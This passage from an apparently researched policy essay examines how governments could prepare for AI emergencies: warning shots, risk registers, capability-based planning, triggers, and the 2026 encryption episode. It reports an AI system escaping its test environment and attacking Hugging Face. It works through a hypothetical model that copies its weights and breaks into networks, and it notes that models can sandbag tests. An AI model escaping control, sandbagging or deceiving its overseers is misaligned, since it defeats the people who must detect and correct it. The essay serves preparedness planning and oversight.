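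Nobody knows where X and Y are, but X depends partly on how closely people are watching. An open letter to Congress from the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) describes an OpenAI system that broke out of its test environment through an unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to complete its assigned task. Barak could reasonably count this as the kind of survivable failure he predicted. But according to Public Citizen, OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion for a week, so a system might not need to be very good at hiding.

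Researchers also have to understand the signs they find. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OceanGate, whose tourist submarine carried sensors to monitor its hull. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a lasting change in strain. The company kept diving, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. The analogy is a fair warning against collecting measurements without a theory of what they mean, but it doesn't show that AI researchers will fail to develop one.

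The claim that a superintelligent system would give no warning is plausible, but people could still have learned something useful by then. The claim also applies only to the most extreme form of one type of emergency, loss of control.

### Whether people would learn the right lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for defending against pandemics. The disaster would then speed up AI development.

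Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious in order to study them. Afterwards, scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of this should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Yet as of August 2025, such research continued around the world with few restrictions, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Soares called pandemic policy an easy practice run for AI, because only a few researchers wanted the dangerous experiments, while enormous commercial interests favour rapid AI development.

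Two of the strongest sceptics about warnings therefore rely on a comparison with COVID-19 themselves. This is consistent, because they are comparing how governments react, not how viruses and AI systems behave. But planners make the same kind of inference, and the sceptics' version is open to the same complaint that it relies on one case. Readers of Soares's post offered several cases where governments did act, including the repair of computers before the year 2000 and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.

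Yudkowsky and Soares use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make a different point. The American government responded in part by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A shock can produce drastic action, but the action may depend more on who has a plan ready than on what caused the shock.

Repeated false alarms could weaken the reaction further. In *The Lemoine Effect*, named after a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm too early. They argue that others rightly dismiss it, but keep dismissing it after the technology has improved.

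Events in 2026 support the prediction of a confused response better than the prediction of no response. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, according to a US Senate letter (2026). The department cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow finding about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models. The government acted on the warning, but its order restricted users by nationality, which has no obvious connection with a flaw in the safeguards. When the White House intervened over the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, it had no specific legal authority to block the release and no thresholds for deciding when to do so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has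 begun*.

The AI company employees who wrote to the government in July focused more narrowly on AI that automates AI research. They said the tools for a deliberate slowdown did not yet exist and wanted help developing them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Fortune, 2026). Their request suggests that people can draw a relevant lesson before a catastrophe, though a letter from employees is much easier to produce than a policy.

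Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments need people who are ready to act before any warning comes. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly advise drafting treaties in advance, but Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to halt frontier AI development now.

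## The case for planning from needed powers, not past crises

Some planners want to prepare for AI emergencies without depending on how closely the next one will resemble 2008 or COVID-19, which supporters and critics of the comparisons dispute. They would imagine many different AI emergencies, work out what a government would need to be able to do in each, and first prepare the capabilities useful in the most scenarios. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. Planners may draw ideas from a past crisis, but they wouldn't give a capability priority just because it worked in 2008.

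Mengesha and colleagues set out a detailed method for applying the idea to AI. They contrast it with the usual practice, in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Britain's pandemic plan is one of their main examples of how this approach goes wrong.

### Britain's influenza plan

From 2005 until the eve of COVID-19, British risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency facing the country. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, explains how that ranking shaped the plans. Officials wrote a single worst-case scenario for each kind of danger. In the 2019 scenarios, an influenza pandemic killed 820,000 people, while an outbreak of any other new infectious disease killed 200. The second scenario relied on data from the 2002 to 2003 SARS outbreak, even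 though the government's expert committee had said that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like event.

Britain had scenarios for a huge influenza epidemic and for a small outbreak of some other disease, but neither covered a huge epidemic of a disease other than influenza, such as COVID-19.

The influenza scenario also assumed mass illness, so planners focused on coping with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to stopping the spread. They had no system for testing and contact tracing that could be scaled up for a pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the plans did not anticipate people without symptoms passing on the virus. If carriers feel well, telling the sick to stay at home misses many infections, and testing becomes one of the few ways to find them. According to Hallett, the government virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy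 when it first encountered the virus.

This episode is better evidence against relying on one scenario than against learning from history. Past crises do seem to have misled planners, and even the official likelihood of a pandemic, 3 per cent a year, came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century. But Hallett also concludes that SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. Officials had the right warning from the past but drew too narrow a scenario from it.

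Writing more scenarios takes staff, and Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that the secretariat did not realistically have the capacity to plan for many kinds of pandemic. Hallett still agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had advised the government to write a range of scenarios for each risk and to give likelihood less weight when setting priorities.

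### Why risk registers miss new dangers

A country's risk register lists the emergencies it should prepare for, and a danger must meet certain conditions to be included. A footnote in Hallett's *Module 1 Full Report* for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the British cut-offs. In 2014 and 2016 officials left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. In 2019 they left out anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years.

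A risk register that covers only the next two years can leave out a danger that becomes much more likely later. Suppose experts think that AI models cannot yet escape their developers' control, and put the chance of an escape at one in a million over the next two years but one in fifty over the five years after that. The register would leave the danger out today. By the time the danger qualified, the government might have two years left to pass a law, hire specialists and sign agreements with cloud companies.

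The likelihood floor, which Mengesha and colleagues also blame, probably does less harm because it is so low. Anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening within two years would include it. Estimating the likelihood is a bigger obstacle. One expert might say 1 in 50 and another 1 in a million, with no past cases to show who is closer. The 2019 instructions, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, told departments to base each scenario on background information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent, but an emergency that has never happened has no precedent and little data.

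Britain has since changed some of this. The Cabinet Office's July progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), gives the horizon as two to five years and says pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. The government is also considering using several scenarios for each risk, with changes to its method due from 2027.

In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control of AI. The minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that does its damage gradually, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate register kept by the science department (Jarvis, 2026). In July, the government added seven risks to the national register (Defence Online, 2026). The additions that the Cabinet Office lists include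 cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and interference in elections, but not loss of control.

### How the method works

Mengesha and colleagues start with four classes of threat: loss of control, power concentration, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no questions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, they ask whether few or many people have the AI system, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For cyberattacks, they ask whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several scenarios fit one combination, they choose the most severe. Four complete classes would make 32 scenarios, and their library has just under 30.

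The grid makes it harder for planners to fill the library with whatever already worries them. The US government once derived a list of the capabilities it needed from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, and this skewed the list toward terrorism. The grid does not remove bias, because somebody still has to choose the three questions, but other people can see that choice and dispute it.

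Next comes the list of powers. Mengesha and colleagues define each one as an action on a target. "Contain" is an action and "compute" (the computers that AI runs on) is a target, so together they mean that a government can cut an AI system off from its computers. Their list has 65 such powers. For every power in every scenario, a rater answers three pass-or-fail questions, which they call gates:

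- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this power? If it doesn't, the rating stops there.
- **Deployable:** could a competent government improvise the power in time, without having prepared it?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically take its place?

A power that fails the deployable gate stays on the list. The failure means that the government has to prepare it beforehand.

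The rater then scores the action's effectiveness and externalities, each on a three-point scale. For effectiveness, 1 means the outcome is the same as if nobody had acted, and 3 means the action changes the course of the crisis. Externalities are the negative effects of the action itself. Here, 1 means the action takes only money and effort, and 3 means it causes harm that lasts years after it ends or that falls on people who faced little of the original danger.

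Finally, the government chooses a decision rule that sets the ratings a power must have to count as needed. A cautious government might want only powers that do no harm to bystanders, while one that fears extinction might look only at the worst scenarios.

### An escaped model, step by step

The example below is the escaped model that copies its weights onto rented cloud computers. The details and ratings are invented to illustrate the method.

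Suppose an AI model escapes at midnight on Monday and copies itself to machines at two American cloud companies. The developer notices at noon and tells the government. The copies break into business networks to get money for more machines, and on Thursday some of them reach computers abroad. Only one company had the model, the harm is tangible and AI has not begun to improve itself, which puts the scenario in one of the eight categories for loss of control. Its severity is 2 (global catastrophe), on a scale where 1 is a national catastrophe and 3 is a threat to human existence.

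For the power to cut off computing, for example, the rater first works out when the government would use it. That is the earliest moment when the power is needed, a government acting in good faith would know that it should act, and the order would reach its target. At midnight the power is needed, but nobody in government knows that. All three conditions first hold at noon, so the rater judges the power as if the government used it then.

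Shutting down the rented machines at noon would probably end the crisis, so the power scores 3 for effectiveness. It scores 2 for externalities because other customers would lose service for some days. It is necessary because nothing else would stop the copies. To test whether the government could improvise the power, the rater considers the situation on Wednesday night, the last moment before delay makes the result worse. A government without the legal authority to order the shutdown probably could not obtain it in under three days, so the power fails the deployable gate and has to be ready in advance.

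The power to mobilise institutions means putting one agency in charge and bringing in the others. It would speed up the whole response but would not stop any copies by itself, so it scores 2 for effectiveness. It uses only staff time, so it scores 1 for externalities. It is also necessary if we assume that the agencies would otherwise obstruct each other.

| Decision rule | What a power needs | Cut off computing | Mobilise institutions |
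|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, externalities at most 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3, externalities at most 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2, externalities 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Pass | Pass |
| Worst-case | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2, severity 3 | Fail | Fail |

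The rater repeats this for every scenario in the library. A power's score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. A single uncertain fact can change the result. For example, if one copy had already reached a foreign computer by noon on Monday, the cut-off would be only partly effective and would fail the decisive-only rule. Mengesha and colleagues therefore ask raters to write down their assumptions and reasons before scoring.

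### What the pilot found

So far Mengesha and colleagues have tried the method only on a small scale. They rated 13 of the 65 powers, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of outside experts. They treat the numbers as illustrations and say the ranking is tentative.

Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, or about one in the library, and containing an AI system's deployment had the highest score, at 32 per cent. Coordination seems to help a little in almost any emergency, while containment is useful in fewer emergencies but can end the crisis.

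Coordination may rank high partly because it is such a broad power. It is hard to think of an emergency in which mobilising institutions would be no use, so coordination will tend to rank high under any rule that gives weight to breadth. It is still a sensible place to start, because it requires so little. A government could name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check that its officials already have working relationships with AI developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. If larger trials produce the same ranking, the government could take these steps without first settling how likely an AI emergency is.

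The pilot also roughly estimated how much better existing institutions would cope with biological and cyber threats than with loss of control and power concentration. The gap between the powers the scenarios required and those a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for power concentration, compared with 38 per cent for biological and 36 per cent for cyber scenarios.

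Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 powers, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had all 12 and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the powers may in effect have none. That is probably too strong, because shutting down most of the copies could give the government more time even if it didn't end the crisis. But their conclusion is still a good reason to test the whole response together as well as each part.

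The method measures what powers governments would need, not what any particular government has, and it does not specify triggers for emergency action. Because every scenario counts equally, the results also depend implicitly on the mix of scenarios in the library. Adding ten more cyberattack scenarios, for example, would make the powers that help against cyberattacks look more important. Planners could weight the scenarios by likelihood instead, but that would require the predictions that the method is supposed to avoid.

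Hammond's capacity problem applies here too. With 28 scenarios and 65 powers, there are 1,820 pairs to rate, each on five criteria and ideally by several experts. Mengesha and colleagues say a shortage of person-hours limited them to 13 powers. They tried using language models as raters, but think someone would have to check these ratings against expert judgement before relying on them.

### Two plans built on fewer scenarios

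Other planners have studied a single type of emergency in depth. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, covers only loss of control, from detection through escalation to containment. The researchers found that developers and governments had not agreed on which warning signs matter and had no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

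Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, regular exercises by developers, protection for whistleblowers and fast containment measures. They also suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents. These recommendations complement those of Mengesha and colleagues, who say which powers to hold but not when to use them. A government that had prepared a cut-off order would still need a threshold for using it, which Somani and colleagues found missing.

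Akash Wasil, who proposed the AI office modelled on the pandemic office, also wrote an older study with three co-authors. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with three threats: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who get round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, they described a plausible scenario, asked how the government would detect and respond to it, and listed the gaps.

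In the study's loss-of-control scenario, a company's new model makes AI research ten times faster, and the company lets it do much of that research because it fears a less careful competitor will get there first. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. The study's ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and government auditors inside the companies.

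Legislators have since closed part of this gap. California and the EU now require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But these laws do not give officials the powers to find the cause of an incident, contain the damage and repair it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a report is useful only if the official who receives it can do all three.

Wasil and colleagues cover three quite different threats, so it is unfair of Mengesha and colleagues to say that earlier studies of this kind each examine one class of threat in depth and leave out the rest. The weakness of Wasil and colleagues' approach is that three hand-picked scenarios cannot show whether a hotline or a team of auditors would help in a fourth.

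### Where the list of powers comes from

One objection is that the list itself comes from past crises. Mengesha and colleagues took some of their actions from the phases of a standard guide to computer security incidents, and their action-on-a-target format from defence and homeland security planning. Wasil and colleagues draw on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, and model their auditors on the inspectors who work inside nuclear plants. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, looks to civil defence and the preparations that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 for ways to make society more resilient to AI accidents. The ratings have the same problem, because when no state has ever used a power, raters can only guess how well it would work, and most will base the guess on the emergencies they know.

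The objection is right about where the powers come from, but planners still have to test each power against the new scenarios. Guaranteeing bank deposits, for example, would not apply to the escaped model but would apply to a cyberattack that set off a bank run. Planners have to check every power against every scenario, so they cannot choose only the comparisons they like.

Testing every power against every scenario would also have helped before COVID-19. In their scenario for a small outbreak like SARS, British planners assumed that contact tracing would bring the disease under control. Hallett found that they never considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and needed a similar system as a first step.

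The method is much weaker at finding a power that nobody has thought of, because the raters score only what is already on the list. Planners could partly remedy this by showing the raters each scenario without the list and asking what would have to happen for the emergency to end. If the raters named something that none of the 65 powers could do, the planners would know the list was incomplete.

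## Recognising an emergency before anyone is harmed

In 2008 and 2020, officials knew something was wrong because people were losing money or falling ill, and those losses and illnesses gave them a rough idea of how serious it was. An AI emergency could instead begin with a capability jump, which is a large rise in what AI systems can do over a period too short for outside institutions to adjust. When a model first becomes able to design a pathogen or break a common form of encryption, nobody outside the company that built it has lost anything yet. A government that waits for visible harm will act too late, perhaps after the first attack, even if it has every power it needs.

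### What officials could watch in 2008 and 2020

The best-known measure of trouble between banks was the gap between the interest rate at which banks said they could borrow from each other for three months and the rate markets expected on overnight loans over the same period. A bank that lends for three months risks the borrower failing before it repays, while an overnight lender risks very little, so the gap roughly measured how much banks distrusted one another. Until August 2007 it was about a tenth of a percentage point, or $250,000 on a three-month loan of $1 billion. It rose several-fold within weeks after the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds whose mortgage securities it could no longer value. In October 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed, the gap reached about 3.6 points, or $9 million on the same loan.

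US house prices had peaked in 2006, so this signal came about a year after the trouble began. It still came thirteen months before Lehman failed, which gave regulators plenty of time, but they had no way to tell how the strain would end. The gap stayed well above normal for a year without a collapse, and somebody watching it in the spring of 2008 could have concluded that the banks were coping.

Fund failures were easier to interpret, but they came after losses had already happened. Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in the summer of 2007 after betting on subprime mortgages. The money market fund that had lent to Lehman cut the value of its shares to 97 cents one day after the bankruptcy, when the run was already starting.

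The interest-rate gap also depended on banks reporting their own borrowing costs honestly, and some did not. During the crisis, Barclays and other banks understated their costs to look healthier, and regulators fined Barclays in 2012. Outsiders were suspicious as early as 2008, partly because the price of insuring banks' debts implied much more risk than the banks' own figures did.

In 2020 the signals were counts of people, and each lagged behind infections by a different amount. The lags below are approximate figures for Britain, with infections doubling every three days.

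| Signal | Lag behind infection | Growth in infections during the lag |
|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 5 days | 3-fold |
| Hospital admissions | 10 days | 10-fold |
| Deaths | 3 weeks | 128-fold |

### What a week was worth

Late figures were still useful in 2020, because officials who knew the lag and the doubling time could work out what a delay would cost. Suppose a country has 100 infections on day 0. If it stops the growth on day 21, it has 12,800. If it waits until day 28, it has about 64,500. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting number:

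2^(7/3) ≈ 5

If cases double every three days, acting a week earlier reduces the number of cases when the measure takes effect by a factor of about five. The rest of the wave is smaller by the same factor, provided infections then fall at the same speed either way. With a doubling time of six days, acting a week earlier would cut cases only by a factor of about 2.2.

The calculation assumes steady growth and a measure that works equally well on either date. Neither assumption was quite true in 2020, when many people started avoiding each other before their governments told them to. But a minister could still weigh a rough estimate of the benefit against the disadvantages of closing schools a week sooner.

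### Why a capability jump has no case count

If the number of victims on day 0 is zero, the epidemic formula gives zero on every later day, however dangerous the situation is. An AI ability that nobody has yet misused has no victims, but its first misuse could cause a national disaster, with no earlier growth in the number of victims for officials to measure.

Officials could try to measure something else, such as how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task. This is more promising, but success rates can mislead. If a cyberattack has 20 steps, all of which must work, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the attack about once in 87 attempts. At 95 per cent per step it will succeed about one time in three, and at 99 per cent about four times in five. Officials who tested only complete attacks would therefore see almost no success and then a sudden leap,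 even though testing each step would have shown fairly steady improvement.

Testers with access to the model could get some warning of an attack if they knew in advance which steps it required, but a clever model might find a shorter attack that they had not anticipated. They also could not extrapolate as epidemiologists do, because nothing like contagion keeps a model's abilities growing at a fixed rate, and a new training method can change that rate suddenly.

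This makes it very hard to estimate how much harm a week's delay would do. If one company has a dangerous model and keeps it secure, acting a week later might do no harm. But if somebody steals the model's weights on the sixth day, the delay might make a containable problem permanent.

### The encryption warning of 2026

The US government faced this problem in 2026, when AI developers found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in the Axios exclusive *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the episode to private conversations that began in the summer between the Trump administration and the frontier developers.

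Outsiders' one hint came on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found using its Mythos Preview model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. A careful reader could learn that AI models were now helping to produce original code-breaking research, but not how much further the unreleased models had gone.

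VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The administration then asked the companies to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal it.

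In a public warning on 2 December, the NSA told the owners of systems that hold classified information to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In the release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the agency called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that recent advances in AI did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

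The two messages can both be true, although they sound contradictory. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a spy copies an encrypted diplomatic message in 2026 and reads it in 2030, the theft happened in 2026, but the victims may not know for years, if ever. Visible losses would therefore be a poor guide to whether there is an emergency, even after the harm had begun.

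Officials did not say which encryption methods the discoveries affected, so experts searched the NSA's guidance for clues. It told operators to find and remove several methods, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the experts' guesses. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main families of web encryption were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred that somebody might have found a way to attack a widely used method without a quantum computer. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), other experts said there was no evidence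 that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly.

Bitcoin depends on cryptography, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. Traders in 2026 had little information until officials spoke, whereas in 2007 the market moved before officials did because the banks lending to each other had their own reasons for doubt.

On 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer quantum-resistant standards. The companies were still moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They would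 not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. Epidemiologists could estimate how far British case counts lagged behind infections, but without those dates outsiders cannot work out how long this warning took.

### Whether the research stopped

Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei writes that the administration asked for one but that it was unclear whether all the companies complied. In a Reuters report published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two anonymous sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They said Google had nearly stopped its work in November, and one said Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

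In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a request or a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. When Reuters asked about the pause, OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, and Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond.

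These accounts are compatible, since a company can stop looking for new weaknesses while it locks away the ones it has found. Most of the work probably stopped. The Reuters sources gave a month for two of the companies. The Information and The New York Times had already reported pauses at OpenAI, and the Times had also reported one at Anthropic. But no company has publicly confirmed a pause. Soghoian goes further than the evidence when he writes that the NSA has shut the research down, because the Reuters sources described a request. It isn't publicly known what would have happened if a company had refused.

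The NSA may now want something firmer. The Reuters sources said it had proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### Acting without losses

The episode is good evidence that a government can act on a capability before it has visibly harmed anyone. Officials asked for a pause and pushed for new encryption when there were no known victims. This counts against the view that governments respond only to disasters. It also counts somewhat against the argument that no useful warning will come before the worst AI emergency, although nobody suggests that these models were trying to hide their abilities.

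But the officials relied on information that the developers chose to give them. In 2020 doctors in any hospital could notice unusual pneumonia, and no single organisation could have hidden it for long. In 2026 a developer that wanted to avoid a pause could have reported less, or reported later. To their credit, Anthropic and OpenAI did report what they had found, but a warning system that depends on developers' goodwill might fail if a company is less careful or competition is fiercer.

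The government also acted largely in secret for months. Some secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed warning would have helped attackers before defenders had replaced anything. VandeHei calls the official approach smart and proactive. Soghoian objects that the vague announcement caused panic, and that a rushed upgrade would be far more costly and disruptive than a planned one. His objection is strongest against the wording of the December warnings, because officials could have said more clearly how urgent the problem was without describing the attack.

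Encryption was also an unusually easy case. Mathematicians can check a claimed attack by working through it, and the NSA already employed people who could do so. The remedy, quantum-resistant encryption, already existed. According to Geo News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it. If a developer instead reported that its new model might be deceiving its overseers, officials would have no proof to check and no agency with decades of experience in the problem.

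They also had time. If Joyce is right that this was not a tactical emergency, it falls outside the hours-to-weeks limit that defines an AI emergency. The government has shown that it could respond to a warning over several months, but not yet that it could recognise an emergency over a weekend.

### Capability tests as triggers

If harm comes too late to serve as a trigger, a test of what the model can do could serve instead. OpenAI took precautions on this basis in September 2026, without waiting for anyone to be hacked. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. This is a form of staged release, in which a developer gives a new model or ability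 to selected defenders first, and to others later or never.

OpenAI also had a large financial interest in the decision because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It chose to be cautious, but a developer that sets its own threshold and judges its own test results can do the opposite. Models can also recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, which an honest developer could miss.

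Tests can also miss an ability because the testers spend too little. The developers reportedly told the government that they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, so the danger depended on the budget as well as the model. Suppose a model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a serious flaw on each try. Testers who run it 100 times have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it succeed even once, while an attacker who can afford 50,000 tries has a better than 99 per cent chance. A useful trigger would therefore state how much the testers must spend, and ideally estimate what a rich attacker could do with more.

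The US government seems to have its own triggers, but it has not published them. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If that is right, officials act on tests before release. But developers can't prepare for thresholds they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether those thresholds are too strict or too loose.

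### Computing power as a trigger

A simpler trigger is the amount of computing used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts, so this signal can come months before any test. It also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which abilities are dangerous.

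Computing power is only a rough guide to what an AI model can do. Two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in ability if one developer has better algorithms or data.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better methods cut that by three quarters each year. Next year it would take 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the year after about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

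It seems best to use computing power to decide which developers must run dangerous-capability tests, and the test results to decide when to act. A small developer with an unusually good method could still build a dangerous system with too little computing power to be required to test it.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Triggers that go off before any harm will sometimes be false alarms. In early 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Thirteen fell ill and one of them died, and blood tests suggested that about 230 had caught it. The virus resembled the one that scientists then linked to the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

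The virus did not spread beyond the base, and the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak, but vaccinations still began on 1 October. About 45 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign in December, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases, and some patients died. David Sencer, who had championed the campaign as head of the federal disease-control agency, lost his job.

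The decision may still have been reasonable in March. Suppose there was a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and vaccination would have prevented half of the deaths. The campaign would have saved 5,000 lives on average, far more than the side effects killed. Officials also feared that if they waited, influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the next US health secretary, criticised officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time. Making the vaccine cost money but hurt nobody, so officials could have made it in the spring and decided in the autumn, with six more months of evidence, whether to inject 45 million people.

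An AI trigger could work in similar stages. A worrying test result might first lead to a second test by independent experts and tighter security around the model, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. More disruptive steps, such as stopping a line of research, could require that the second test confirm the result and that officials set a date for review. In a fast emergency, both stages might have to happen on the same day, but officials could still agree on them beforehand.

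The encryption pause shows why the most disruptive steps need a review date. One Reuters source said it had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The comparison overstates the setback, because the pause covered cryptography research and not the development of new models. But the pause also delays the search for weaknesses that defenders need to know about. By the end of 1976 it was clear that there was no swine flu epidemic, and Neustadt and Fineberg could study what had gone wrong. Outsiders can't study the pause in the same way until the government or the companies publish what they found.

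## When the evidence is held by private developers

A trigger based on test results works only if somebody with the power to act learns the results. The US government learned of the encryption weaknesses of 2026 because the developers told it. Officials in 2008 and 2020 also lacked information, but many people held pieces of it, and officials had legal or scientific ways to get more. If only one company has the facts that define an AI emergency, planners can't count on anybody outside the company to notice it.

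### Banks, viruses and unreleased models

American law has long let federal examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. By 2008 the largest banks had teams of examiners working in their offices all year, but much of the risk was outside those banks. The insurer AIG, for example, had promised to cover losses on tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities through a unit that state insurance regulators had no power to supervise. An examiner at a bank could see what AIG had promised that bank, but not how many others it had promised the same thing.

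Outside researchers depended on the Chinese government for access to the coronavirus's genome only briefly. Government laboratories had decoded it by early January 2020, and officials had told laboratories not to publish without permission. On 11 January a team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the genome anyway, through a colleague in Australia. Within a week, a Berlin laboratory had designed a test without a sample of the virus, and Moderna had settled on the sequence for its vaccine. From then on, any properly equipped laboratory could study the virus and check what others reported about it.

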